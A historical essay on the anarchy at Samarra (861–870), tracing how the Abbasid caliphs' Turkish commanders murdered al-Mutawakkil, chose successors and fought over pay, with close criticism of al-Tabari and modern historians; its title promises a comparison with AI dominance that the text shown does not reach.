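# The anarchy at Samarra (861–870) and what it suggests about stability under AI dominance

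## The caliphs and their Turkish army before 861

Historians call the years 861 to 870 the anarchy at Samarra. During this time, the soldiers of the Abbasid caliphs took control of the office they were supposed to serve. Samarra, a city on the Tigris north of Baghdad, was then the capital of the Muslim empire. In December 861 Turkish officers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in his palace there. Four more caliphs reigned in the next nine years, and violence ended at least three of their reigns. The Turkish commanders also killed many of one another. Their army was still young in 861. The caliph al-Mu'tasim had built most of it, first as a prince and then during his reign from 833 to 842, and some of the men he had acquired himself were still in command when al-Mutawakkil was killed.

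A caliph (the Arabic word means successor or deputy) claimed to lead the whole Muslim community as successor to the Prophet Muhammad, who died in 632. He commanded the armies, appointed governors and judges, and received an oath of allegiance when he took office. From about 750 the office belonged to the Abbasids, the descendants of the Prophet's uncle al-Abbas. No firm rule settled which Abbasid should hold it. A caliph could name heirs, but brothers, sons and cousins all had some claim, and after al-Mu'tasim every caliph who lived at Samarra was a son or grandson of his. A Turkish general might therefore choose the caliph from many candidates, but he could not plausibly take the office himself because he was not an Abbasid.

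### Why al-Mu'tasim wanted outsiders

Between 811 and 813, the brothers al-Amin and al-Ma'mun fought a civil war over the caliphate. Baghdad and its garrison, the Abna', backed al-Amin, who lost. The Abna' were Arabs from Khurasan in the east who had moved to Baghdad and become the mainstay of the first Abbasids. C. E. Bosworth, who translated part of the chronicle of al-Tabari (the main source for all these events) as *Storm and Stress along the Northern Frontiers of the 'Abbasid Caliphate* (1991), thinks that al-Ma'mun never trusted the Abna' again and looked for soldiers elsewhere. Bosworth follows the historian David Ayalon here, and concedes that the medieval writers do not state this motive explicitly. Al-Ma'mun's younger brother, al-Mu'tasim, did much of the recruiting. Men from the Central Asian steppe had no relatives in Baghdad and no old attachment to a rival prince, and they depended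 on their patron for everything they had.

Events in 838 seemed to justify the choice. As al-Mu'tasim marched home from sacking the Byzantine city of Amorium, a group of officers plotted to replace him with al-Ma'mun's son. Bosworth describes the plot as largely the work of Arab and Khurasani commanders, with the Turks Ashnas and Bugha the Elder conspicuously loyal, and he thinks their influence grew as a result. But Daniel Pipes, in *Turks in Early Muslim Service*, finds that Turks also played a major part in the conspiracy, including one assigned to murder his own drinking companion, Ashnas. If Pipes is right, the Turks did not act as a single body even under the caliph who had gathered them.

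Arabic writers used "Turk" loosely for various peoples from beyond the Persian-speaking lands, and the term overlapped with names such as Khazar, Sogdian and Farghanian.

### Where the soldiers came from, and how many there were

The geographer al-Yaʿqūbī, in *The Works of Ibn Wāḍiḥ al-Yaʿqūbī*, recorded the testimony of Ja'far al-Khushshaki, whom al-Mu'tasim, while still a prince, used to send to Samarqand to buy Turks from the local ruler. Ja'far brought back a group every year. Other Turks came from private owners in Baghdad, including Ashnas, Itakh, and Wasif, who all later became powerful men. Wasif had been an armourer in his owner's household. Al-Yaʿqūbī places these household purchases after 833, but that can't be right for all of them, since al-Tabari dates the purchase of Itakh, a Khazar who worked as a cook, to 814 or 815, and Ashnas was already fighting beside al-Mu'tasim a few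 years later.

The caliphs also acquired Turks without buying them. Pipes collects reports of two thousand Ghuzz Turks whom al-Ma'mun received from Kabul as captives in 826–27, and of slaves whom the governors of Khurasan and Samarqand sent west every year with their taxes. Late medieval writers claimed that demand drove the price of one Turkish slave to 100,000 or 200,000 dirhams (silver coins, nominally thirteen to the gold dinar). These figures are hard to believe as ordinary prices, but they may be based on a few famous sales.

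The estimates of how many soldiers all this produced range from the plausible to the absurd:

- About 3,000 by the end of al-Ma'mun's reign in 833. Al-Yaʿqūbī had this from al-Khushshaki, who did the buying, though it covers purchases for al-Mu'tasim and not captives or tribute.
- 4,000 in 828. This is the number of Turks who went with al-Mu'tasim to Egypt, according to the Egyptian historian al-Kindi and a much later writer, Ibn Taghribirdi.
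- 4,000, 8,000, 18,000, 38,000, 50,000 or 70,000 after 833. Pipes gathered these totals from eight medieval authors, several of whom lived centuries afterwards. They give numbers of slaves, with no muster roll or pay list behind them.

Unlike most of the high figures, the low ones have a traceable basis. Purchases continued after 833, and the men had children, so the army of 861 was probably larger than 4,000, but nobody can tell from this evidence by how much. For what follows, the size of a great commander's personal escort may be more useful than the size of the army. When Itakh rode towards Baghdad in 849 on his way home from Mecca, he had three hundred of his own men and pages with him. These were separate from the thousands of rank and file who lived on the caliph's pay.

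### Samarra

The people of Baghdad clashed with the new Turkish soldiers. One of al-Tabari's informants told him that the Turks galloped through the streets and knocked down men, women and children. The Abna' then dragged them off their horses and wounded them, sometimes fatally, and Turks were often found murdered in their quarters. On a feast day an old man stopped al-Mu'tasim in the road and cursed him for bringing in foreigners who made orphans and widows. The caliph went home and did not appear on horseback again until exactly a year later, when he led the festival prayers and rode out of Baghdad for good.

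The story is perhaps a little too neat. Al-Tabari also preserves a less dramatic explanation from Ahmad b. Khalid ("b." stands for *ibn*, "son of"), the official whom al-Mu'tasim sent to buy the land in 834. The caliph told him that he feared the soldiers of the Harbiyya, the Baghdad quarter where the Abna' lived, would rise and kill his *ghilman*. The singular, *ghulam*, means a boy or youth, but writers of the time also used it for pages, servants and armed retainers. He wanted to be upstream of Baghdad so that he could move against it by land and water if its garrison caused trouble. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since al-Mu'tasim was protecting his Turks from the city while keeping a force within reach of it. The historian M. A. Shaban doubted that the new troops were as unruly as reported, but Bosworth sees no good reason to reject what several early writers say.

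After trying several other sites, al-Mu'tasim settled about seventy-five miles upriver, where there was little besides a Christian monastery. Ahmad b. Khalid remembered paying the monks 500 dirhams, but al-Yaʿqūbī puts the price at 4,000 gold dinars, roughly a hundred times as much. Building began in 836.

Al-Yaʿqūbī describes the plan street by street. It was meant to keep the Turkish troops separate. Ashnas and his men received land at al-Karkh, to one side of the built-up area, with orders to build their own mosques and markets. Another commander, Khaqan 'Urtuj, settled with his men beside the palace he had built, and Wasif settled beside the game park. Their only neighbours were to be soldiers from Farghana, another Central Asian region, and even these had their own lanes facing the Turkish ones. No merchant could live among them. Each settlement had a small market with grocers, butchers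 and other essential trades, so that the men had little reason to go into town. Other troops also had their own areas. The Maghariba, whom modern scholars identify as Arab tribesmen conscripted in the Nile Delta, lived mostly along the river, and the Shakiriyya, whose name comes from a Persian word for servant, had land on another avenue.

The caliph also arranged the soldiers' families. He bought slave women for the Turks to marry and forbade them to marry into the Arabic-speaking population. Their children, too, could marry only among themselves. The government paid the wives fixed stipends and entered their names in its registers. No Turk could divorce or leave his wife. The soldiers drew pay from the treasury, and disputes over that pay later became dangerous. The commanders also held estates in the city, and al-Mu'tasim gave each officer a district to develop across the river, where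 new canals, one of them named after Itakh, watered orchards and palm groves.

Some historians have suggested that al-Mu'tasim wanted a guard with no ties to anyone else for his own safety. Joel Kraemer, who translated the next part of al-Tabari's chronicle as *Incipient Decline* (1989), argues that, if so, the plan backfired, because isolating the Turks probably helped them consolidate their power. I think that is likely but not proven, and the layout suggests that it needs some refinement.

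Al-Mu'tasim settled each Turkish commander with his own followers in a separate quarter, so a soldier had daily reason to look to his commander and much less reason to look to Turks elsewhere in the city. The Turks' separation from the rest of society was not complete either. Al-Fath b. Khaqan, the son of Khaqan 'Urtuj, grew up steeped in Arabic literature, collected a great library and became al-Mutawakkil's close friend.

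### Were they slaves?

Al-Tabari often calls the Samarra soldiers *mawali* (singular *mawla*), meaning freed slaves or clients who remained tied to a patron. Ashnas appears as "mawla of the Commander of the Faithful" (the caliph) on surviving glass weights and vessel stamps. Other writers call him a *ghulam* or a *mamluk* (an owned person). Historians disagree about what status these words described.

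Patricia Crone, Ayalon and Pipes described the Turkish army as a slave army, the first of a type that Muslim rulers used for a thousand years. Pipes's *Military Slaves* (Middle East Forum, 2000), a digest of his 1981 book, explains how such armies worked. A ruler bought foreign boys, preferably about twelve years old, converted them to Islam and trained them for five to eight years to be skilled soldiers loyal only to him and to one another. But this picture comes mainly from later and better-documented armies. Pipes admits that evidence from before the thirteenth century is meagre, and he assumes that where soldiers of slave origin came to dominate, a system for buying and training them must have existed for at least thirty years. That assumption is reasonable, but it is not evidence that al-Mu'tasim ran such a system.

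In *Samarcande et Samarra* (2007), Étienne de la Vaissière starts from Central Asia instead. He argues that the recruits were mostly grown men captured in war, that the caliphs wanted them because they could already fight, and that their slavery was a brief stage in joining Muslim society. Nobles and soldiers from the region, Iranian as well as Turkish, brought their own hierarchies to Iraq. On this view, the trained slave army came only in the 870s, as a remedy for the disorders of the 860s.

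Matthew Gordon, whose *The Breaking of a Thousand Swords* (2001) is a full history of the Samarra Turks, has since answered him. Gordon accepts that Bugha the Elder was an adult when captured, since he had sons with him, but finds too little evidence to say the same of the rest. His larger objection is to the word "brief", because a freed man could hold high office and still carry the stigma of slavery, depend on the patron who had freed him, and feel bound to others who had been enslaved.

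Both sides accept that many of these men arrived as slaves, but they disagree about where the soldiers' ties to one another came from. De la Vaissière argues that the men arrived with ranks and loyalties already formed, while Gordon argues that these ties formed largely through enslavement and life at Samarra. The commanders' careers do not settle the question. Itakh and Wasif were working in Baghdad households when al-Mu'tasim bought them, so neither man closely resembles a boy fresh from the steppe or a captured warrior.

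### Generals as governors, and the end of Itakh

By the 840s the leading commanders held high political office as well as military command. Al-Mu'tasim made Ashnas governor of Egypt in 834, and Ashnas kept the post until his death about ten years later, though he lived at court and left the work to deputies. The next caliph, al-Wathiq, crowned him and, by al-Yaʿqūbī's account, put him in charge of everything from Samarra to North Africa. Itakh held Yemen, then Egypt after Ashnas, and at some point Khurasan as well. These offices brought in revenue, which the commanders' secretaries managed. When al-Wathiq fined the leading secretaries in 843–44, al-Tabari records that he took 400,000 dinars from Itakh's secretary, as much as the new farmland around Samarra yielded in a year, and a million from Ashnas's secretary and his staff. Kraemer suspects that al-Wathiq was attacking the two generals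 through their money, but the fines did them little lasting harm.

Al-Mutawakkil, who became caliph in 847, moved directly against one of them, Itakh, who by then controlled the Turks, the Maghariba, the regular army, the intelligence service and the palace. Earlier caliphs had also handed Itakh people they wanted dead. One night, while drinking on an excursion outside Samarra, al-Mutawakkil insulted Itakh, who thought of killing the caliph. Al-Mutawakkil apologised the next morning ("You are my father and you have reared me"). Back in Samarra, he had someone suggest to Itakh that he ask permission to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. Itakh asked, and set off with great honours. Once he had gone, al-Mutawakkil gave his post as chamberlain to Wasif.

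On the way back, in 849, Itakh meant to bypass Baghdad. Ishaq b. Ibrahim, who ran the city's police, wrote to him that the caliph wanted him to enter the city and receive its notables. Ishaq lined the bridge with troops. His guards let Itakh's pages move ahead until only a few remained beside him, then admitted about three with him to the palace where he was to stay. Ishaq had already had its riverside stairs demolished. When the door closed behind him, Itakh looked round and exclaimed, "They have done it!" From his cell he reminded Ishaq that he had once protected him against the orders of two caliphs, and Ishaq responded by improving the rations of Itakh's sons. Itakh died in irons that December, of thirst according to one of al-Tabari's informants, and Ishaq called in judges to certify that the body bore no marks.

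According to a remark in the account, Itakh could never have been seized in Samarra, where his men could have killed all his opponents. The remark was made with hindsight, but al-Mutawakkil's effort to get Itakh away from the city suggests that he thought the same. The caliph could still destroy a commander if he caught him away from his followers and had another force, such as Ishaq's, to use against him. In al-Tabari's telling, no Turkish commander comes to Itakh's defence, and one of them got his job.

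### Al-Tabari and his informants

Al-Tabari lived from 839 to 923 and was about twenty-two when al-Mutawakkil died. He was a religious scholar of Baghdad, a Sunni and a supporter of the central government, who once taught the sons of al-Mutawakkil's vizier (chief minister) for ten dinars a month. He did not witness the great events but often named people who had. His account of Itakh's arrest cites a secretary who rode out with Ishaq, and his account of the imprisonment cites a servant who stood at the cell door. He copied letters and decrees into his text and probably saw police and intelligence reports. Where informants disagreed, he usually set down both versions and left the reader to choose, which makes his history untidy to read but very useful. He also left things out, and says that he told only part of the story of al-Mutawakkil's murder.

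Tayeb El-Hibri, in *Reinterpreting Islamic Historiography* (1999), reads al-Tabari's account of the Samarra years as literary drama, in which the rough, untaught Turk is partly a stock figure whom city people in Iraq would have recognised. This is a fair warning, since speeches, omens and neat reversals may have been shaped to carry a moral. Al-Yaʿqūbī includes an omen too, in which a monk foretells that a great king will rebuild Samarra with companions whose faces are like birds of the wasteland. But al-Tabari also gives much detail about the Turks' offices, money and quarrels among themselves, which a writer who only wanted to lament them would probably have left out. Dates, appointments and sums deserve more trust than the reported last words of dying men.

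The leading figures of the period, with their ends, were these:

| Person | Position | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| al-Mu'tasim | Caliph, 833–842 | Died of illness |
| al-Wathiq | Caliph, 842–847 | Died of illness |
| al-Mutawakkil | Caliph, 847–861 | Turkish officers killed him |
| al-Muntasir | Caliph, 861–862 | Died after six months, possibly of poison |
| al-Musta'in | Caliph, 862–866 | Abdicated after a civil war; his successor had him killed |
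| al-Mu'tazz | Caliph, 866–869 | Died of ill-treatment after the commanders deposed him |
| al-Muhtadi | Caliph, 869–870 | Turkish soldiers killed him |
| al-Mu'tamid | Caliph, 870–892 | Died in office |
| Ashnas | Commander, governor of Egypt | Died about 845 |
| Itakh | Commander, chamberlain | Died in prison, 849 |
| Bugha the Elder | Commander | Died 862, at over ninety by one account |
| Utamish | Commander, vizier to al-Musta'in | Soldiers killed him, 863 |
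| Baghir | Officer, one of al-Mutawakkil's killers | Rival commanders had him killed, 865 |
| Wasif | Commander, chamberlain | Soldiers killed him, 867 |
| Bugha the Younger | Commander | Al-Mu'tazz had him killed, 868 |
| Salih b. Wasif | Commander, son of Wasif | Followers of Musa b. Bugha killed him, 870 |
| Bayakbak | Commander | Al-Muhtadi had him killed, 870 |
| Musa b. Bugha | Commander, son of Bugha the Elder | Died 877 |

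## How the commanders killed one caliph and chose others, 861–862

In 849 al-Mutawakkil could still lure a powerful commander away from Samarra and leave him to die in chains. Twelve years later Turkish officers killed al-Mutawakkil in his palace, and the following summer three commanders met to choose a caliph. By then the commanders had dominance, meaning the power to remove whoever holds the highest office, whether or not one holds it oneself. A ruler, by contrast, holds the office, and governors, judges and taxpayers treat his orders as lawful. None of the commanders could become caliph, so after each removal they had to find another Abbasid, who might have plans of his own.

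Samer Mahdy Ali, in *Singing Samarra (861–956)*, points out that later historians traced the guards' presumption back to 847, when they made al-Mutawakkil caliph with little regard for the rest of his family. Kraemer reads al-Mutawakkil's brief transfer of the court to Damascus as an attempt to escape their influence. The move failed for reasons that remain obscure, though the sources mention the climate and a mutiny of Turkish troops over pay.

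### The quarrel at court

Al-Tabari's account of the murder begins in October 861, when al-Mutawakkil ordered letters drawn up to confiscate Wasif's estates around Isfahan and in the Jabal, the mountain country of western Iran. He meant to give the estates to his friend al-Fath b. Khaqan. The letters reached the sealing office on 14 October. Wasif heard of the order and then confirmed that the caliph had given it.

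Al-Mutawakkil was also falling out with his eldest son, al-Muntasir. Years earlier he had named three sons to succeed him in turn: al-Muntasir, al-Mu'tazz and al-Mu'ayyad. By 861 al-Fath and the vizier, 'Ubaydallah b. Yahya, were promoting al-Mu'tazz. On 5 December, the last Friday of Ramadan, the caliph felt too ill to lead the public prayer and told al-Muntasir to do it. Al-Muntasir had already got up to ride there when the two advisers proposed al-Mu'tazz instead. After al-Mu'tazz gave the sermon, they kissed his hands and feet, and he rode back to his father in the caliph's own procession. Three days later, at the feast ending Ramadan, al-Mutawakkil again chose al-Muntasir to lead the prayer, but 'Ubaydallah persuaded the caliph to go himself to prevent rumours about his health. A large crowd had come to Samarra for these prayers, so al-Muntasir was passed over twice in front of people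 whose allegiance he would need as caliph.

On the evening of 10 December, al-Mutawakkil, who was drinking, abused al-Muntasir, made him drink too and threatened to have him killed. He had al-Fath cuff al-Muntasir twice on the back of the neck, then called on the company to witness that he had deposed him as heir. He also mocked al-Muntasir's name. He said he had called him al-Muntasir ("the Victorious"), people had turned that into al-Muntazir ("the Expectant"), and now he was "the Impatient". Al-Muntasir answered that beheading would be easier to bear. Al-Tabari's informant for this scene heard about it from one of the women listening behind a curtain.

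### The night of 10 December

As he left, al-Muntasir took the chamberlain, Zurafah, by the hand and asked him to come along. Zurafah objected that the caliph had not yet risen. Al-Muntasir said he wanted to discuss marriages between Zurafah's children and those of Utamish, a Turkish commander close to him. Kraemer thinks al-Muntasir was trying to win Zurafah over. He was also drawing away the man in charge of the palace gatekeepers.

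Bugha the Younger, who was on duty at the curtain of the women's quarters, then told the caliph's drinking companions to go to their rooms. Al-Fath protested that it was too early. Bugha replied that he had orders to clear the hall once the caliph had drunk seven measures of wine, and that the caliph had already drunk fourteen. Everyone left except al-Fath, a black slave called 'Ath'ath and four servants. Bugha had locked every door but the one to the riverbank, and the killers came in through it. The guard that night belonged to Bugha the Elder, but he was away near the Byzantine frontier, so his son Musa was commanding it. Musa, who was the caliph's cousin, was one of the killers.

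Abu Ahmad, a younger son of the caliph, ran into the assassins on his way to the privy and shouted at them. Al-Mutawakkil asked Bugha what was going on, and Bugha said they were only the night patrol. The men backed away when they heard the caliph's voice, and Bugha told them that they were as good as dead already and might at least die honourably. They came back, and an officer named Baghlun struck the caliph on the shoulder and ear. Another officer, Baghir, joined the attack. Al-Fath put himself in front of his friend the caliph, and an officer called Harun cut al-Fath open. Harun and Musa then killed al-Mutawakkil.

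Most of this comes from 'Ath'ath, who said that a blow to the head had kept him from doing more for his master. Zurafah's deputy said instead that 'Ath'ath ran away and that Bugha the Younger himself killed al-Fath. Nobody can now settle who struck which blow, but in both versions Bugha has a central role and Turkish officers do the killing.

The conspirators had gone to Wasif beforehand, worried that the plan would fail and they would be killed. He told them not to fear, but they were not satisfied and asked him to send some of his sons. He sent five, including Salih. The request was sensible, because encouragement alone would have done Wasif no harm if the plot failed, but with five sons among the killers he could hardly disown the conspirators or wait to see who won. The sons were late, though, and 'Ath'ath noted that they had not yet arrived when the others lost their nerve.

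Al-Muntasir needed to get hold of his brothers before anyone else did. He sent a servant, Sa'id the Younger, to tell al-Mu'tazz that their father had choked on a drink and to bring him in. Meanwhile, the vizier 'Ubaydallah forced three locked doors, reached the river and took a skiff to al-Mu'tazz's house, but did not find him there. By morning at least five thousand men had gathered around the vizier, and some said twenty thousand. They included Abna', Persians, Armenians and Arab tribesmen, and they offered to attack the killers. 'Ubaydallah may have had enough men to win, but he refused because the other side held al-Mu'tazz, which left him with no prince to put on the throne.

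At the palace, al-Muntasir's secretary, Ahmad b. al-Khasib, asked a colleague whether he had two or three words for an oath of allegiance, and the colleague drew one up on the spot. Anyone who broke it would forfeit his property to the poor, lose his slaves and his wives, and owe thirty pilgrimages to Mecca. In the morning, only hours after al-Mu'tazz had heard the story about the drink, Ahmad read the notables a letter in which al-Muntasir claimed to have killed al-Fath for murdering al-Mutawakkil.

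### Fear, land and the succession

The evidence that the commanders acted in self-defence is thin. An informant whom al-Tabari does not name told him that al-Mutawakkil and al-Fath had arranged a lunch for Thursday 12 December with a courtier, 'Abdallah b. 'Umar al-Bazyar. They meant to have al-Bazyar assassinate al-Muntasir, and to kill Wasif, Bugha and other Turkish commanders. If that is true, the Turks struck little more than a day before the lunch, which is suspiciously convenient for them. Al-Bazyar also appears later at al-Muntasir's court, comforting him after a nightmare and recommending wine, which is odd if al-Bazyar had been chosen to kill him. Sa'id the Younger adds that al-Muntasir's party had heard of men whom 'Ubaydallah had posted along the road to kill al-Muntasir. But Sa'id belonged to that party, and even he says that al-Muntasir had arranged al-Mutawakkil's murder with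 the Turks before leaving the palace.

The evidence that property was the motive is stronger. The order against Wasif has a date, a place and an office, and a storyteller would have had little reason to invent such dull details. The order alone explains only Wasif's motive, but the other commanders had all seen what happened to Itakh, and Kraemer describes al-Mutawakkil as getting rid, almost systematically, of the men who had helped his father found Samarra. A commander who learned that Wasif was losing his estates could reasonably expect worse, even if he had heard nothing about the lunch. The commanders were therefore probably afraid, even if there was no plot against them.

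Besides their motives of fear and land, the killers needed a plan for the next morning. Al-Muntasir gave them one, since he was a grown man, the first heir, and had his own reasons to hurry. How much he knew beforehand is disputed. Bunan, one of his companions, describes him as surprised by the news, but this is hard to believe because al-Muntasir removed Zurafah at just the right moment. In al-Yaʿqūbī's short account, which Ali quotes, the Turks incited al-Muntasir after his father had mistreated him.

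Ali's main concern is how the story grew. Ibn Qutayba, who died in 889, gave the murder one sentence and mentioned neither the son nor the guards. His contemporary al-Dinawari left the murder out. Al-Yaʿqūbī gave it a few lines, and al-Tabari told it as a full drama. Ali suggests that the laments of al-Buhturi, a court poet, raised questions about guilt and fate that people then answered in prose as they told the story at literary gatherings. Some of the omens may well come from these retellings, such as the green silk gown that al-Mutawakkil had torn in half on his last day so that nobody could wear it after him. Ali's suggestion is much less helpful in explaining the letters about land near Isfahan. The earlier writers may also have known more than they wrote, since, as Ali says, the palace was full of people who could have talked.

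### The six months of al-Muntasir

Al-Muntasir owed his office to the commanders, but he could still send one of them away from the capital. Ahmad b. al-Khasib, now his vizier, was on bad terms with Wasif and wanted him out of Samarra. Al-Muntasir told Wasif in front of the court that the Byzantine emperor was moving against the frontier, and that either Wasif or the caliph himself would have to march. Wasif had no choice but to volunteer. He received about ten thousand men and, later, orders to stay on the frontier for four years.

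The commanders got what they wanted on the succession. Ahmad warned Wasif and Bugha that if al-Muntasir died, al-Mu'tazz would come to power and wipe them all out. The Turks pressed al-Muntasir to remove his brothers al-Mu'tazz and al-Mu'ayyad from the succession in favour of his own young son, and he eventually gave in. Al-Tabari places this forty days into the reign but dates the brothers' abdication to 27 April 862, more than four months in. Al-Mu'ayyad agreed at once. Al-Mu'tazz refused, and the caliph's messengers pushed him into a room and shut the door. Al-Mu'ayyad went in and found him crying. "This right killed your father," al-Mu'ayyad said, and urged him to give it up before it killed him too. Each brother then wrote that he had been a child when his father named him heir and was not fit to be caliph.

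Al-Muntasir received his brothers with the Turks standing by. He swore that he had no ambitions for his son. He pointed to the *mawali* and said that they had urged him to make his brothers step down, and that he feared one of them would have taken a blade to his brothers if he had refused. He said he could have had the murderer killed, but that the blood of all the *mawali* together was not worth that of one brother. This is a plain description of dominance by somebody living under it. But in his letter to the governors, al-Muntasir insisted that his brothers had asked to step down and that nobody had forced them.

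Al-Tabari reports this scene from al-Mu'ayyad through his tutor, the grammarian Ya'qub b. al-Sikkit, but Kraemer notes that the tutor died in 860 or 861, before it happened. Either the name is a mistake or someone else used it. The abdication is better attested, because al-Tabari copied out the documents and they fit what the commanders did next.

Al-Muntasir died at Samarra on 7 or 8 June 862, at about twenty-four, after an illness. Nothing else about his death is certain. Some of al-Tabari's informants blamed an inflamed throat that killed him in ten days, and others a stomach complaint that took about three. In another report, his head swelled up after a doctor put oil in his ear. Several people said he was poisoned. In one version, a physician bled him with a poisoned lancet, then fell ill himself and died after his own pupil bled him with the same lancet. The longest version survives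 in a single manuscript, though Kraemer thinks it belongs to the original text. In it, the Turks are frightened because al-Muntasir keeps calling them murderers of caliphs when he is drunk. They pay a servant 30,000 dinars to poison him and also bribe the doctor, who poisons a pear before he tries the lancet.

Kraemer concludes that the Turks evidently had al-Muntasir killed, but these reports are too weak to establish that. The physician who dies by his own lancet belongs in a moral tale, and al-Tabari remembered hearing people say, when al-Muntasir took office, that he would last only six months, like a Persian king who had killed his father. The Turks had a motive if al-Muntasir did talk about them in that way, but a fever followed by a bleeding could also have killed a man of twenty-four without foul play.

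### The council of June 862

The commanders met in the Haruni palace the next day. *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate* (1985), George Saliba's translation of part of al-Tabari's chronicle, describes an arrangement that Ahmad b. al-Khasib had worked out in advance. The commanders of the Turks, the Maghariba and the troops from Ushrusana in Central Asia swore to accept whomever Bugha the Elder, Bugha the Younger and Utamish accepted. Because they swore before anyone had settled on a name, no officer could hold out for his own candidate. Wasif was on the frontier and had no say.

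The commanders ruled out all of al-Mutawakkil's sons because they had killed their father and feared that a son who became caliph would kill them. But they wanted to keep the caliphate in the family of al-Mu'tasim, whom they called their patron, so they chose one of his grandsons, a twenty-eight-year-old who took the title al-Musta'in. Utamish became his vizier.

A later writer, al-Suli, gives a fuller account of the discussion, which the editors of the Arabic text printed in a note. His informant had it from Bugha the Elder's secretary, who had administered the oath. According to the secretary, the commanders first agreed on Ahmad, a son of al-Mu'tasim, but the court scholar Muhammad b. Musa talked them out of it. Muhammad argued that Ahmad believed he had deserved the caliphate more than al-Mutawakkil and that the commanders had kept him from it, so he would never respect them. He asked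 whether they would not prefer a man who honoured them. Muhammad also had a private reason to oppose Ahmad, who was a friend of the philosopher al-Kindi, whom Muhammad hated.

Everyone accepted this except Bugha the Elder. He wanted a caliph whom the commanders would fear and respect, because then they would stay with him. He said that "if we brought someone who fears us", the commanders would compete with and kill one another. The others kept arguing that al-Musta'in would be in their debt if they treated him with honour, and Bugha eventually gave way.

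Bugha did not explain his reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. The caliph gave out governorships, estates and pay. If the commanders feared him, each would have to ask him for these and accept a refusal, and a man who attacked a colleague would have to answer to him. A frightened caliph would be less of a threat to the commanders as a group, but he would sign whatever the nearest armed man put in front of him. Every commander would then want to be the nearest, and would have reason to fear the others.

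The warning matches later events so closely that it is a little suspicious. Bugha's secretary had reason to remember his employer as the one man who foresaw what would happen, and al-Suli wrote after the outcome was known. The details about Muhammad b. Musa's grudge make the account more credible, since they add nothing to its moral. Even if someone invented the speech afterwards, it would still show how people close to these events explained them.

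### Why they still needed an Abbasid

The new caliph's first morning showed how much the commanders needed a caliph. On 9 June they dressed al-Musta'in in the caliph's robes and sent him to the Public Audience Hall. An official walked ahead of him with a spear that, by tradition, the king of Abyssinia had given to the Prophet. About fifty horsemen of the Shakiriyya then charged the troops lining the way, shouting for al-Mu'tazz. Other cavalry and people from the markets joined them, perhaps a thousand in all, and some of the guards at the gate changed sides. Many men died on both sides. The crowd broke into the armoury, and soon bath attendants and sellers of barley juice were carrying shields and spears and killing Turks who passed through the streets.

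The rioters still wanted an Abbasid caliph, but one with a better claim than a grandson of al-Mu'tasim whom hardly anyone had expected to rule. If a Turkish general had made himself caliph, all his enemies could have rallied to al-Mu'tazz, and many of his friends might have joined them. The other commanders would have had no obvious reason to obey him either, since he would have been one *mawla* among many. The commanders owed their standing, their titles and, formally, their governorships to the Abbasid house.

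The commanders also needed obedience in places where they had few soldiers or none. They sent the text of the oath to Muhammad b. 'Abdallah b. Tahir, the governor of Baghdad, who at once summoned the Abbasid notables, the officers and the troops, and paid the soldiers their allotments. In October al-Musta'in appointed Muhammad's nephew to govern Khurasan, far to the east, where the family had long been in power. A verse that Saliba quotes describes a caliph "in a cage, between Wasif and Bugha", repeating their words like a parrot. The commanders still needed a caliph to speak for them, because men like Muhammad and his nephew took their appointments from a caliph, even one whom three generals had picked the day after his predecessor died.

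The soldiers in Samarra had to swear allegiance to al-Musta'in before they could draw their pay. Bugha the Elder fell ill that August and died on the day the new caliph visited him. Bugha's son Musa took over his duties.

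## Pay, and the soldiers' revolt against their own commanders

An ordinary soldier at Samarra lived on his allotment (*rizq*, plural *arzaq*), which the treasury owed him every two months or so. A new caliph also owed him a bonus in return for his oath. The commanders had much more income. David Waines, who translated this part of al-Tabari's chronicle as *The Revolt of the Zanj* (1992), explains that they profited from tax farms. A tax farmer promised the treasury a fixed sum from a district and kept whatever he could collect beyond it. The commanders also received estates from the caliphs and sold offices. When 'Isa b. al-Shaykh became governor of Ramla, in Palestine, in December 866, al-Tabari heard that he had paid Bugha the Younger 40,000 dinars for the post, or at least guaranteed him the money.

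All of this came out of the taxes that paid the rank and file, so a commander who gained another estate usually left less in the treasury for his own men. The commanders also put their families on the pay register. Early in 865, after a violent quarrel among the commanders, al-Musta'in fled to Baghdad with Wasif and Bugha the Younger, and several officers came from Samarra to ask him to return. He reminded them that he had let them enrol about two thousand of their children as soldiers and count some four thousand of their daughters as married women, presumably so that the daughters could draw the stipends that al-Mu'tasim had set up for soldiers' wives. If his numbers are roughly right, the register had gained about six thousand people who could not fight, nearly as many as the seven thousand men in the army that Samarra sent against Baghdad a few weeks later.

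### One year's army and two years' taxes

Al-Tabari reports an estimate that the Turks, the Maghariba and the Shakiriyya required two hundred million dinars in the Muslim year 252 (January 866 to January 867), equal to two years of the land tax (*kharaj*) of the whole empire. In the foreword to his translation of al-Tabari, George Saliba writes that a year's government had come to cost as much as two years of tax revenue, but the estimate covers only the army and leaves out the court, the judges and the caliph's other expenses.

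The sum of two hundred million gold dinars cannot be right. Wasif and Bugha the Younger hired fighters at two dirhams a day in 866, and the caliph al-Muhtadi offered the Turks the same rate in 870. At that rate a soldier cost about seven hundred dirhams a year, so the sum would have paid more than three and a half million soldiers for a year. "Dinars" is probably a mistake for "dirhams". The empire's land tax would then be a hundred million dirhams a year, which is plausible given the 17.5 million that arrived from Fars and al-Ahwaz, in south-western Iran, in January 870.

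Even if the sum was in dirhams, it would have paid about 280,000 men at two dirhams a day, many times more than any force that al-Tabari describes at Samarra. The commanders' own stipends, their dependants and several years of arrears might explain part of the difference, and exaggeration the rest. The estimate is weaker evidence of the army's actual cost than of a belief at the time that this cost far exceeded tax revenue.

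A smaller episode early in 865 supports the same conclusion. The officers who had failed to bring al-Musta'in back returned to Samarra, freed al-Mu'tazz from a small room in the palace and made him caliph, about a year before he ruled the whole empire. He ordered a bonus of ten months' allotments for everyone, but the officials could not find the money and the soldiers got two months' worth. Al-Musta'in had left around 500,000 dinars in the treasury at Samarra. His mother's treasury held close to a million and his son's another 600,000, together more than three times as much as the state's.

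### What the civil war did to the taxes

The empire now had two caliphs, and both wanted the same revenue. Al-Musta'in wrote to the tax collectors in every region, telling them to send their money to Baghdad and nothing to Samarra. In the district of Radan, one of the Maghariba had collected 12,030 dinars when a Kurdish officer on al-Musta'in's side demanded the money, captured him and took him and the money to Baghdad.

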